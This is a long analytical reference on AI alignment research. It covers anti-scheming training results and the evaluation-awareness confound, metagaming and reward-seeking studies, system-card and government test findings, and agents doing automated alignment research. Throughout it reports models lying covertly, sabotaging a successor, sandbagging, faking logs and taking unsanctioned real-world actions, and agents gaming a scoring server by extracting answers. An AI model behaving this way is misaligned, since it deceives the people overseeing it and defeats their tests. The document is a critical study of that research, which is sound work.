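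The team did two things that make the result more credible. They settled the wording of the spec about a month into the project and never changed it in response to test results. They also had about six people spend several days reading the full chain of thought of every flagged sample (one run of a model through an environment). To exclude honest confusion, the team counted only samples in which the model plainly reasoned its way to deceiving someone. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the rates. If it doubled them evenly, the ratio between the rates before and after training would stay the same.

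The covert action rate of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, and that of the smaller o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. The researchers designed the test situations to tempt the models, and Hobbhahn warned that the rate in ordinary use must be far lower, though nobody outside the labs can measure it. The rates are also averages over very different tests, so they have the same drawbacks as the averages in the weak-to-strong study. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked how much the 13% depended on pressure in the prompt, Hobbhahn said that pressure and strong goals raised it, but that the team had not broken the figure down because the groups would have been too small to compare reliably.

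In most of the remaining covert actions, the model reasoned as though it had never seen the spec. In others, it cited the rule against lying and then lied, which Hobbhahn found hard to explain. Very rarely, it invented a principle that permitted the lie.

### A smaller gain in ordinary conversations

Another measurement is closer to what users might notice. OpenAI's internal Chat Deception evaluation uses conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, including prompts that might lead a model to claim, for example, that it has improved a user's code when it hasn't. Anti-scheming training reduced deception in these conversations from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of 2.2. The post does not specify whether the tested model was o3 or o4-mini.

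OpenAI rightly cautions that the figure is "not directly comparable" with the others, because it was measured differently. Conversations are also unlike the multi-step tasks on which the models trained, and a method can work less well on unfamiliar material for ordinary reasons. So the gap between a thirtyfold and a twofold reduction doesn't measure how much the gain shrinks in real use. But the drop from 31.4% to 14.2% is the better guide for a company that wants to know whether to expect fewer false claims from its chatbot, and one deceptive answer in seven is still a lot on prompts of this kind.

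OpenAI did not fully understand why the reduction was not larger, but named awareness of evaluation as one possible factor. The reasoning would be that realistic conversations look less like tests, so a model that had learned to behave well in tests would be less careful in them. This fits the rival explanation but does not prove it. Apollo Research's post omits Chat Deception.

### The rival explanation

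The researchers measured "verbalized" evaluation awareness by searching the chains of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment or honesty. They did not count vaguer remarks, such as that a situation might be a simulation. After training, the share of samples containing such statements rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

Other kinds of training can raise awareness far more. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of an experimental OpenAI model that had gone through reinforcement learning for general ability, with no safety training. Its rate of awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hobbhahn guessed that the model had at some point found the files that graded its work and benefited from reading them. The comparison shows that anti-scheming training is not unusual in raising awareness. The anti-scheming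 result is still confounded, though, because it depends on how the two models changed during their own training.

Remarks about testing might also have no effect on behavior, so the researchers edited o3's chains of thought to find out. They first took samples in which the model had mentioned a test, deleted the mention, and had the model continue until they had versions without one. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. Then they took samples with no mention and inserted one from another of the model's runs, so that it would sound natural. Covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the thought and left the rest alone. The effect is weaker than one might expect because o3 often noted that it was in a test and misbehaved anyway. Hobbhahn suggested that o3 may prioritize finishing a task over seeming well behaved.

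The experiment shows that awareness can lower the measured rate, but not how much of the drop after training came from awareness. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked about testing whether a belief in being watched affected the models more after the training than before, which would have helped answer this. If it did, the training had probably taught them to be careful when they thought they were being watched. Hobbhahn replied that the team had wanted to test this but decided against it because the trained models misbehaved so rarely that the results would have been too noisy.

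This is a good reason to skip only the half of the experiment that inserts thoughts about testing, since that could hardly lower a rate of 0.4% by a measurable amount. Deleting such thoughts could raise the rate, and a moderate number of samples should have been enough to detect a jump from near zero to anything like 24%. A small rise would still have been indistinguishable from noise.

### How small could the reduction be?

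The published figures allow a rough upper bound on how much the trained models' awareness of being tested could have lowered their rate of covert actions. The calculation is this reference's own, and neither OpenAI nor Apollo has endorsed it. It assumes that every sample in which a trained model mentioned a test would have been covert without that awareness. For o3, that adds 4.5% of samples to the 0.4% that were covert anyway.

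| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after training | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Reduction as measured | about 30 times | about 30 times |
| Samples mentioning a test, after training | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Highest covert rate without that awareness | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Smallest reduction | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |

The bound assumes that the covert rate and the awareness rate are averages over the same samples, with the same weights. The descriptions of the two measurements suggest this but don't confirm it. The bound also doesn't adjust the "before" figures, although the models sometimes mentioned tests before the anti-scheming training too. Correcting for that would raise the smallest reduction slightly, to about 3.1 times for o3.

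The worst case is very unlikely. Even the untrained o3, with all mention of testing deleted, acted covertly in only 24% of the edited samples. If the same share applied to the trained o3's test-aware samples, awareness would be lowering the measured rate by about 1.1 percentage points. The true rate would be about 1.5%, and the reduction roughly ninefold. This too is only an illustration, since it uses a rate from a different set of samples.

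Part of the trouble is that a ratio becomes unstable when the final rate is close to zero. For o3, the worst case would cut the improvement from thirtyfold to 2.7-fold, but in percentage points it would fall only from 12.6 to 8.1. For o4-mini, though, the improvement would shrink from 8.4 points to 2.9, a serious loss by either measure.

This bound applies only to the awareness that the researchers counted, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. For awareness to account for o3's entire improvement, it would need to have prevented covert actions in 12.6% of samples, including at least 8.1% of all samples where there was no counted remark. For o4-mini, the corresponding minimum without a counted remark is 2.9%. The published figures don't rule out either possibility. Hobbhahn, who knows the transcripts better than almost anyone, thought that awareness probably explained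 a minority of the improvement, but this was a judgement rather than a measurement.

The counts also depend on people being able to read and trust the models' chain of thought, as OpenAI acknowledges. This was harder than the published snippets suggest. The reasoning could run to many pages, with the longest about the length of *Macbeth*, and it contained strange phrases such as "disclaim vantage" that nobody could interpret with confidence. The odd vocabulary was there before the anti-scheming training, so it probably didn't create the improvement, but it makes both the covert rate and the awareness rate less certain than their decimal places imply.

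### A planted goal and further training

The team also tried the method on a deliberately dishonest model. They first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which they called GPT-5 to make the story believable (the model never had access to the real GPT-5). As a side effect, the model became more covert in situations unrelated to GPT-5. They then applied the usual anti-scheming training.

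*Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a model whose hidden goal mostly faded. The model became less inclined to sabotage, and when it still sabotaged GPT-5, it tended to do so openly. In some cases it announced the sabotage, carried it out, and then emailed people to tell them. Hobbhahn reasonably counted this as a win, since developers can stop sabotage they can see. But when the researchers looked for failures, they still found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue its hidden goal.

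Fabien Roger, a commenter on the forum summary, thought the sabotage experiment was the most reassuring part of the work. His main worry about the other tests was that a model might behave well across high-pressure prompts without this extending to "real" misalignment. The experiment partly addressed that worry, and it went better than he would have predicted. Schoen, whose team ran the experiment, was less impressed, and called it "a bit cheating" to remove the goal with the same mechanism used to instil it. The researchers also did not train the model to resist correction, which Anthropic had done in an earlier study of deceptive models, so Balesni and colleagues noted that they had not tested the method under the hardest conditions.

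A lab may train a model on other things after its safety training, so the researchers tested whether the reduction would last by training o4-mini further on ordinary coding tasks, using more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Its covert rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo Research correctly calls this a slight degradation and points out that 0.8% is still far below the original 8.7%, but the reduction also shrank from 29-fold to 11-fold. The share of samples in which the model cited the spec fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it treated the rules a little more like suggestions.

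Roger noticed that one evaluation had deteriorated far more than the average and asked why. In that evaluation, the model is given no goal and takes a test on which it could deliberately do badly. Axel Højmark, a co-author, replied by posting a section cut from the paper. After the coding practice, the model deliberately failed in 14 of 600 samples, up from 0 of 600, and none of the 14 mentioned the spec. In many of them, the model tried to work out what the graders wanted, wrongly concluded that they wanted a low score, and deliberately did badly. The draft called this "reward process sycophancy".

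Højmark explained that the team had not had time to check the finding as rigorously as they wished, and that it was probably not the full story. Cutting it was defensible because 14 samples from one evaluation are weak evidence, and publishing the draft when someone asked was better than staying silent. But the finding bears directly on the confound. The draft includes a sample from a survey about seeking power, taken by the anti-scheming model before any coding practice. The model reasons that someone will score its answers, that it wants to pass, and that it should therefore choose the options with the least power, which is an example of the rival explanation. The 14 samples also complicate the caveat. Awareness of a test usually lowers the covert rate, but in these samples the model's attention to grading made it more deceptive. Awareness apparently lowers the rate only when the model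 correctly guesses what the test is for.

### "Significant win" or "the easy case"

OpenAI reports the thirtyfold reduction first among its numerical findings, and warns in the next sentence that serious failures remained and that awareness of evaluation may have confounded the results. A later section of the post explains that this awareness could account for some of the reduction and that the gain might carry over less well to real use. This disclosure is clearly better than that of the weak-to-strong post, which omitted one of its two main caveats.

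The wording becomes less careful in the results section. The key findings give 13% and 0.4% as rates of "covert actions", define the term, and state that these actions serve as a proxy. The results section calls the same numbers o3's "scheming propensity" and describes the reduction "in scheming" as "a significant win, about a 30× improvement". No additional experiment supports the stronger term. A reader who starts at the results could think that OpenAI had measured how often its models secretly pursue their own goals, and had nearly eliminated the behavior.

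Others made the same substitution. The short summary published with *Can you just train models not to scheme?* and the episode description from The Cognitive Revolution both report a 30-fold reduction in "scheming behavior". In a written introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin reports a cut of about 97% in "covert rule violations", with "scheming" in brackets as a synonym. Covert rule violation was the behaviour in the training tasks, but the 97% comes from tests of many other behaviours. All three texts mention the models' growing awareness of tests. That caveat was repeated more often than the difference between covert actions and scheming, perhaps because a model noticing that it is being tested makes a better story than a proxy measure does. Hobbhahn also sometimes used "scheming" loosely in conversation, so OpenAI is not solely to blame.

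On the forum, Tomek Korbak asked why the authors called the method anti-scheming training when it trained against covert actions. Schoen replied that the team had started by asking whether training against scheming with the available technique might simply work. They had used deliberative alignment because it was the technique OpenAI had, though it fell short of what they had decided such a technique would need to achieve. Informally, Schoen thought of the paper as showing "that current techniques don't solve the easy case", and was "very unenthusiastic" about attempts to rescue or slightly improve deliberative alignment.

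People on the same project used both "significant win" and "don't solve the easy case" to describe the same numbers, mostly because they were applying different standards. Hobbhahn applied both standards in his talk. In ordinary machine learning, a thirtyfold improvement on tests so unlike the training would be remarkable, and he had expected somewhat less. But ordinary standards assume that the model is not trying to fool anyone, which is what is in question with scheming. By the stricter standard, he saw a small step in the right direction. Apollo Research similarly concluded that the method was "not sufficient for future models".

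The stricter standard seems right for a post about scheming. OpenAI argues in the introduction that a drop in visible misbehaviour is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to hide it. So OpenAI should not have called the drop a win before discussing test awareness, which comes up only after the Chat Deception result. "A large reduction in covert actions, part of which may reflect awareness of the tests" would have been just as short and needed no later correction.

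The strength of the caveat also varies with the author. OpenAI wrote that the results "may be confounded". Apollo wrote in its conclusion that the reduction "appears to be partially driven" by awareness, and the wording on the forum was that part of it is "likely caused" by awareness. The differences are small, but OpenAI, which makes the models, used the mildest wording.

| Question | OpenAI's post | Apollo's post | Forum summary |
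|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two models, 26 evaluations, covert actions as a proxy (later "scheming") | Two models, 26 evaluations, covert actions as a proxy | Two models, 26 evaluations, training on one type of covert behaviour |
| Failure named | Rare serious failures, smaller gain on Chat Deception | Rare serious failures, surviving sabotage goal, wear from further training | Surviving sabotage goal |
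| Failure quantified | 0.4% and 0.3% remaining, 14.2% on Chat Deception | 0.4% and 0.3% remaining, 0.8% after further training | 0.4% and 0.3% remaining |
| Direction of the caveat | Awareness may make the gain look larger | Awareness partly drives the gain | Awareness likely causes part of the gain |
| Fair comparison | Same models without the training | Same models without the training | Same models without the training |

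Each companion post omits a failure that the other reports. OpenAI's post doesn't mention the sabotage goal or the rise to 0.8%, and its text gives no figures for the increase in awareness. Apollo's post includes all of these but omits the modest result on realistic conversations. Most people presumably read only one of the posts, and so get an honest but incomplete account. Neither post mentions the 14 samples, which are reported in a forum comment.

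The choice of baseline is the weakest part of all three accounts. Untrained models are a sensible baseline, but another obvious one is an untrained model with the same page of rules in its prompt. The researchers had already run models that way to produce material for the first phase of training, so doing it again on the 26 evaluations would probably have taken little work. Neither companion post reports such a test. Without one, a reader can't tell how much of the thirtyfold reduction required training and how much OpenAI could have achieved by putting the rules in the prompt.

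## What later work did with the evaluation-awareness caveat

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research warned that their thirtyfold reduction in covert actions might partly reflect the models' awareness of being tested. Later experiments did not resolve this concern, and by December 2026 it had grown. Newer models consider whether they are being tested far more often, and labs have better ways to count how often this happens, but they seldom publish how much it changes the models' behavior.

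### From evaluation awareness to metagaming

The count behind the 2025 caveat included only explicit statements about being tested for alignment or honesty. It would not include a model's worry that "hidden tests" will catch its shortcut, although that worry plainly involves thinking about who will check its work.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) proposed a wider category, metagaming. A tabletop player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move, and by analogy a model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. The two authors, one from Apollo and one from OpenAI, published the post on both organisations' sites in March.

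Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model can metagame without deciding, or even considering, whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. Its reasoning often makes it impossible to tell which of these it thinks it is in. One chain of thought refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" within a few lines. A model that follows a user's instructions only because a monitor might notice a violation is metagaming wherever it is running. A metagaming model can also be wrong, for instance if it recognises an alignment test and then concludes that the graders reward blind obedience.

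Apollo had already reported in 2025 that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during o3's reinforcement learning for general ability. That rise occurred on alignment tests, while awareness on capability tests stayed at zero. But metagaming, the wider category, rose on both kinds of test, so the model was probably learning to think about grading in general rather than just getting better at spotting alignment tests.

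Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether metagaming rose only because the model wrote more and so mentioned everything more often. In Log Falsification, a test in which the model can fake records to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

Another check used Sandbagging QA, which tests whether a model will do badly on purpose. The prompt openly describes an evaluation and warns that a score above a threshold will block the model's deployment. In a variant of the test, a score below the threshold blocks deployment instead. Under many definitions of awareness, it rose during training only in the original version, where the model has a reason to underperform. The awareness rate therefore depends heavily on a test's incentives, so the rate on one set of tests poorly predicts the rate on another.

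Filtering the training data does not seem to prevent evaluation awareness from rising either. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn explained that the anti-scheming team had removed runs that showed evaluation awareness from the data for the first phase of training. Awareness still rose during this very small training run.

The counts are probably too low. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to mean oversight outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. GPT-5 uses "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation. A search for obvious phrases would miss much of this.

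### Before and after alignment training

After reinforcement learning for general ability, OpenAI trained the model further, including alignment training, before releasing it as o3. The anti-scheming training was a separate, later experiment on the released o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released model with a checkpoint saved near the end of the capability training. The results differed considerably across three of their test environments.

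| Environment | Possible misbehaviour | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | Claiming to have finished a task that has no solution | 62.1% → 58.3% | No figures in the text |
| Sandbagging QA | Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | Faking records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

In the Impossible Coding Task, alignment training barely reduced the habit. The paper suggests this may be because a model can pass alignment training by working out what the graders want. When it guesses wrong, adjusting the guess may be easier than learning to care about the user.

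The Sandbagging QA results are harder to reconcile with the 2025 caveat, in which OpenAI presented awareness of a test as something that could make a model look better than it is. On this evaluation, metagaming more than doubled and misaligned actions rose sixfold. The deployed model seemed to underperform at least partly because of the threatened consequences for its deployment or abilities. The authors call such cases rare, but because of them nobody can assume whether awareness raises or lowers a score.

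Misaligned actions fell 136-fold on Log Falsification, and the authors give two possible explanations. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may still reason about the graders but have stopped writing it down. Either would produce the same two low numbers, and in March the authors were still working on a way to tell the two explanations apart.

If both of the earlier rates come from the same samples, at least 50.1% of the late checkpoint's samples contained both metagaming and a misaligned action (54.9 + 95.2 − 100). That is more than nine in ten of the metagaming samples, so thinking about graders did not prevent this checkpoint from taking misaligned actions. If unspoken metagaming explains the deployed model's good behaviour, the later training must also have changed what the model expects graders to reward. That is possible, but it is a more specific claim than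 "the model noticed the test".

A lab could try to remove the ambiguity by penalising metagaming wherever it appears in the chain of thought. Schoen and Nitishinskaya advise caution, because this might only teach the model to hide such thoughts. They prefer to use the reasoning, while it can still be read, to develop better detection methods.

Metagaming is much rarer outside tests. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns in the public product. The two rates are not comparable because they come from different models. They are also only partly reassuring, because if a model's good behaviour in tests depends on reasoning about grading, and that reasoning hardly ever occurs in ordinary use, the tests are a worse guide to ordinary use.

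### Measuring motive instead of behaviour

Counting thoughts cannot settle a case like Log Falsification, where the model may have stopped putting them into words. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo and OpenAI tried another approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which set out to measure why a model behaves as it does. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

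A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader, and checked whether its behaviour followed. The basic experiment used trivial choices of coding style, such as two ways of building a list in Python, for-loops and "comprehensions":

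1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
2. A language model expands the description into fake memos, articles and transcripts, about 4,600 for each of the two preferences. The documents describe what the grader and the users prefer but never how AI models respond, so there is no behaviour to imitate.
3. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
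4. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Many of the results use log-odds instead of plain rates because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to change.

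The opposing preference is included because, in early trials with only one authority, models inferred that everyone else would like whatever style the grader liked, so a change in style was not evidence of motive. The preferences are in documents rather than in the prompt because capable models tend to recognise a stated conflict between grader and user as a test. One model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

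Højmark and colleagues validated the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target, except that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that version. This is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

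They then tested four checkpoints from o3's capability training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the lean towards the grader grew as training went on, while results on conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short Python problems and mixed on two of the other main sets.

A further experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse.

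| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The abstract quotes these rates but not the baseline. The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents. Documents saying that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty barely changed that rate, but those saying that the grader wanted honesty sharply reduced it, which accounts for nearly the whole gap. The baseline doesn't weaken the case for reward-seeking, but the abstract should include it, because without it a reader could easily conclude that the documents taught an honest model to lie.

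The abstract is also selective about a smaller experiment on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. It includes the result for gpt-oss-120b, where the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The smaller rise for Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points, appears only in the body. Both figures concern one choice of style on short Python tasks.

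These results don't measure how much awareness contributed to the thirtyfold reduction, because the experiment used o3 checkpoints that had received no safety training and did not include the anti-scheming models. They do make the rival explanation more credible, since a model from the same line adjusted its honesty to the grader before it had received any safety training. Højmark and colleagues also read the 2025 work as preliminary evidence that alignment training generalises worse when the model is more aware of its graders.

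Their method could in principle be applied to the anti-scheming models, and they suggest it for other traits that evaluation awareness confounds. The test would not be clean, because fine-tuning on fake documents may change more than one belief. The recipe also needed so much adjustment that a finding of no reward-seeking in a new model might just mean the documents hadn't worked. In addition, the evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run.

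### System cards and government tests

Most readers will meet the caveat in a system card, the document that a lab publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic reports in the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model improves on its predecessor on most alignment measures. It at least gives a reason to doubt that improvement in the same paragraph, where it describes the model's verbalized evaluation awareness as "significantly higher than in prior models".

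Companion posts do not always repeat the caveat. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compares the model's alignment with that of Opus 4.8 and adds that its evaluation awareness is "significant, and not always verbalized". In the alignment paragraph of its launch post, Anthropic describes misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's and refers readers to the card for the rest, but does not mention evaluation awareness.

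Outside evaluators have treated the problem as serious for some time. METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR named evaluation awareness as its primary concern with the alignment assessment, and rated its agreement with the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain". Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to near the American level.

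The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, looked for sabotage of safety research by four frontier models and confirmed no cases (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It also found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than the slightly older Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's own card, as Hobbhahn summarised it in his talk, put the two models at similar levels. This disagreement is a reason not to treat any single rate as a fixed property of a model.

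In October 2026 the caveat became part of a dispute about a real incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, during an AISI security evaluation with internet access, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic and AISI both investigated and found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI and Apollo had left the same question open a year earlier, and better access had not settled it.

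AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, whether it was being evaluated. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

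A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and the 96% is not comparable with the 4.5% that OpenAI and Apollo counted for o3, because the tests and definitions differ. With o3, an outsider could limit how much evaluation awareness might have distorted the result by assuming the worst about every sample that mentioned a test. But at a rate of 96%, the same assumption would rule out almost nothing, and only four cases in a hundred would show how the model acts when the idea of a test doesn't come up.

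### Known prevalence, unknown effect

Labs and governments now quantify the caveat better, but mostly by reporting how often models think about tests. They much less often report how far, or in which direction, this shifts a particular alignment score, which readers need to know to correct the score. Even Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the limitation as awareness being "more prevalent than we believe".

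The card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer than most to measuring the effect of evaluation awareness. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state looks for awareness of testing, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This is more informative than counting remarks about being tested, because it includes unspoken awareness and requires some link to behaviour. But a model that suspects a test may become more careful or, as in Sandbagging QA, less honest, and the 43% does not separate the two. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card estimates "neither direction nor magnitude" of the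 effect, both of which the STROBE guideline calls for.

Labs have methods for testing how evaluation awareness affects behaviour, so they have little excuse for not measuring it. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI showed that removing thoughts of a test from o3's reasoning made it take covert actions more often. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic later suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Mythos Preview to see whether its behaviour changed. Publishing an alignment score with and without such suppression would show readers which way awareness shifts the score and by how much, though only for the awareness that the tools can detect.

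Within days of Claude Fable 5.2's release, an outside researcher roughly estimated how much the model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the prompt saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative. It covers one artificial environment, and telling a model about a test may not have the same effect as the model's own suspicion. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test without the extra line, so 34% could underestimate how often it takes the shortcut when it suspects nothing. Still, if one sentence can remove four-fifths of the cheating,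 a low cheating rate for this model is hard to interpret unless the lab also reports how obvious the test was.

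## Gains that did not carry over: automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem from OpenAI's 2023 paper and far outscored a human baseline, but when the researchers tried one of their methods on a production model, it made no detectable difference. A second study in August had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, and more of the gains carried over. In both studies, the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on what the humans had the chance to do.

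### Nine agents against two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the goal of raising a student model's PGR, the share of the performance gap between its weak supervisor and the ceiling model that the student recovers. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents shared findings on a forum, exchanged code, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. The supervisor and student were small Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

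Two of the authors set the human baseline by tuning four methods from earlier papers for seven days, reaching a PGR of 0.23. In five further days, the agents reached 0.97, almost the score of a student trained on correct labels. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, though Wen and colleagues don't report the humans' actual hours. The agents also started with the humans' code for the earlier methods. And the humans were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, so the study shows little about what two researchers would have found with the same freedom.

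The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a method and a separate test set to judge the finished one. Wen and colleagues concede that with unlimited submissions, "essentially our test set is a validation set". Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choices that happened to suit those questions. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions prevented gaming only when the cap was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. That is a good reason not to rely on a cap, but they could still have kept back some chat data that no agent could query.

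These differences probably don't explain the whole lead, since even agents without separate starting directions reached almost three times the human score. The baselines also included the student with a carefully optimised prompt and no training, a comparison that the abstract and post for OpenAI's 2023 study don't mention. The April study is therefore good evidence that agents can search effectively when a computer can score every attempt, but weaker evidence that they do better research than people.

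### Entries that gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and had the student choose it, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. In coding, where the student had to judge whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the program. They also identified which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right.

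Agents also extracted answers from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions, changed its answer to one question, and submitted them again. Whichever version scored higher had the correct answer. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation.

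The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic's news post accompanying the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says that the company detected and disqualified such entries and that they do not invalidate the results. This is convincing for an agent that runs the code to read off the answer. Selecting lucky runs is harder to rule out, because any search that keeps its best result does this to some degree.

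Hacks are also hard to detect in practice. The benchmark for catching them in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a version of the weak-to-strong task, performed by agents built on other companies' models. The median transcript had over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. A reviewer could easily miss it, so researchers who report disqualifying hacks can only have disqualified the ones that were found.

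### From chat to mathematics, code and production

The researchers kept mathematics and coding out of the main search, partly because those tasks were easy to game, and used them to test whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still about double the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. It relied on answers the student gave before training, which were much poorer for code.

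The next test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training system, and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so there was no sign that the method helped. These points are from Anthropic's evaluation, not PGR, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.97.

The method used expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to estimate hidden quantities, which here were the correct labels:

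1. The researchers ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders. Its probabilities show which answer it leans towards, and how strongly.
2. They estimate how often the weak supervisor is wrong on questions of each kind.
3. They combine the two opinions into a new label, using Bayes' rule.
4. They train the student on the new labels, use its improved answers to update the estimates, and repeat.

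An invented example shows where this can fail. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and prefers answer A, while the student gives B a probability of 90%. The probability that A is better is then

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 21%

so the method changes the label to B. If the student gives B only 52%, the same calculation leaves A at 68%, and the label stays as it was. A student with only faint preferences corrects almost nothing, and training on the new labels is much like training on the old ones.

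Wen and colleagues attribute the null result to the base model's preferences on production data, which were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they only asked it to answer "A" or "B" immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but they did not try this. Anthropic also notes that the scoring method was simple and that the trial covered only one idea.

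Both accounts also include a less encouraging explanation, that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. The coding failure fits this explanation, since that method also relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was poor in that setting. One trial can't show whether better questions would have made the EM method work or whether its gain was limited to the small Qwen models.

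### Which method failed?

Anthropic writes in the news post that it tried the agents' "most effective method" on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues describe this method, EM, only as one of the top-performing ideas and list its PGR as 0.78. Another method on the same list reached 0.93, and the record was 0.97. EM may have been in the lead when the production trial began, but neither account mentions this.

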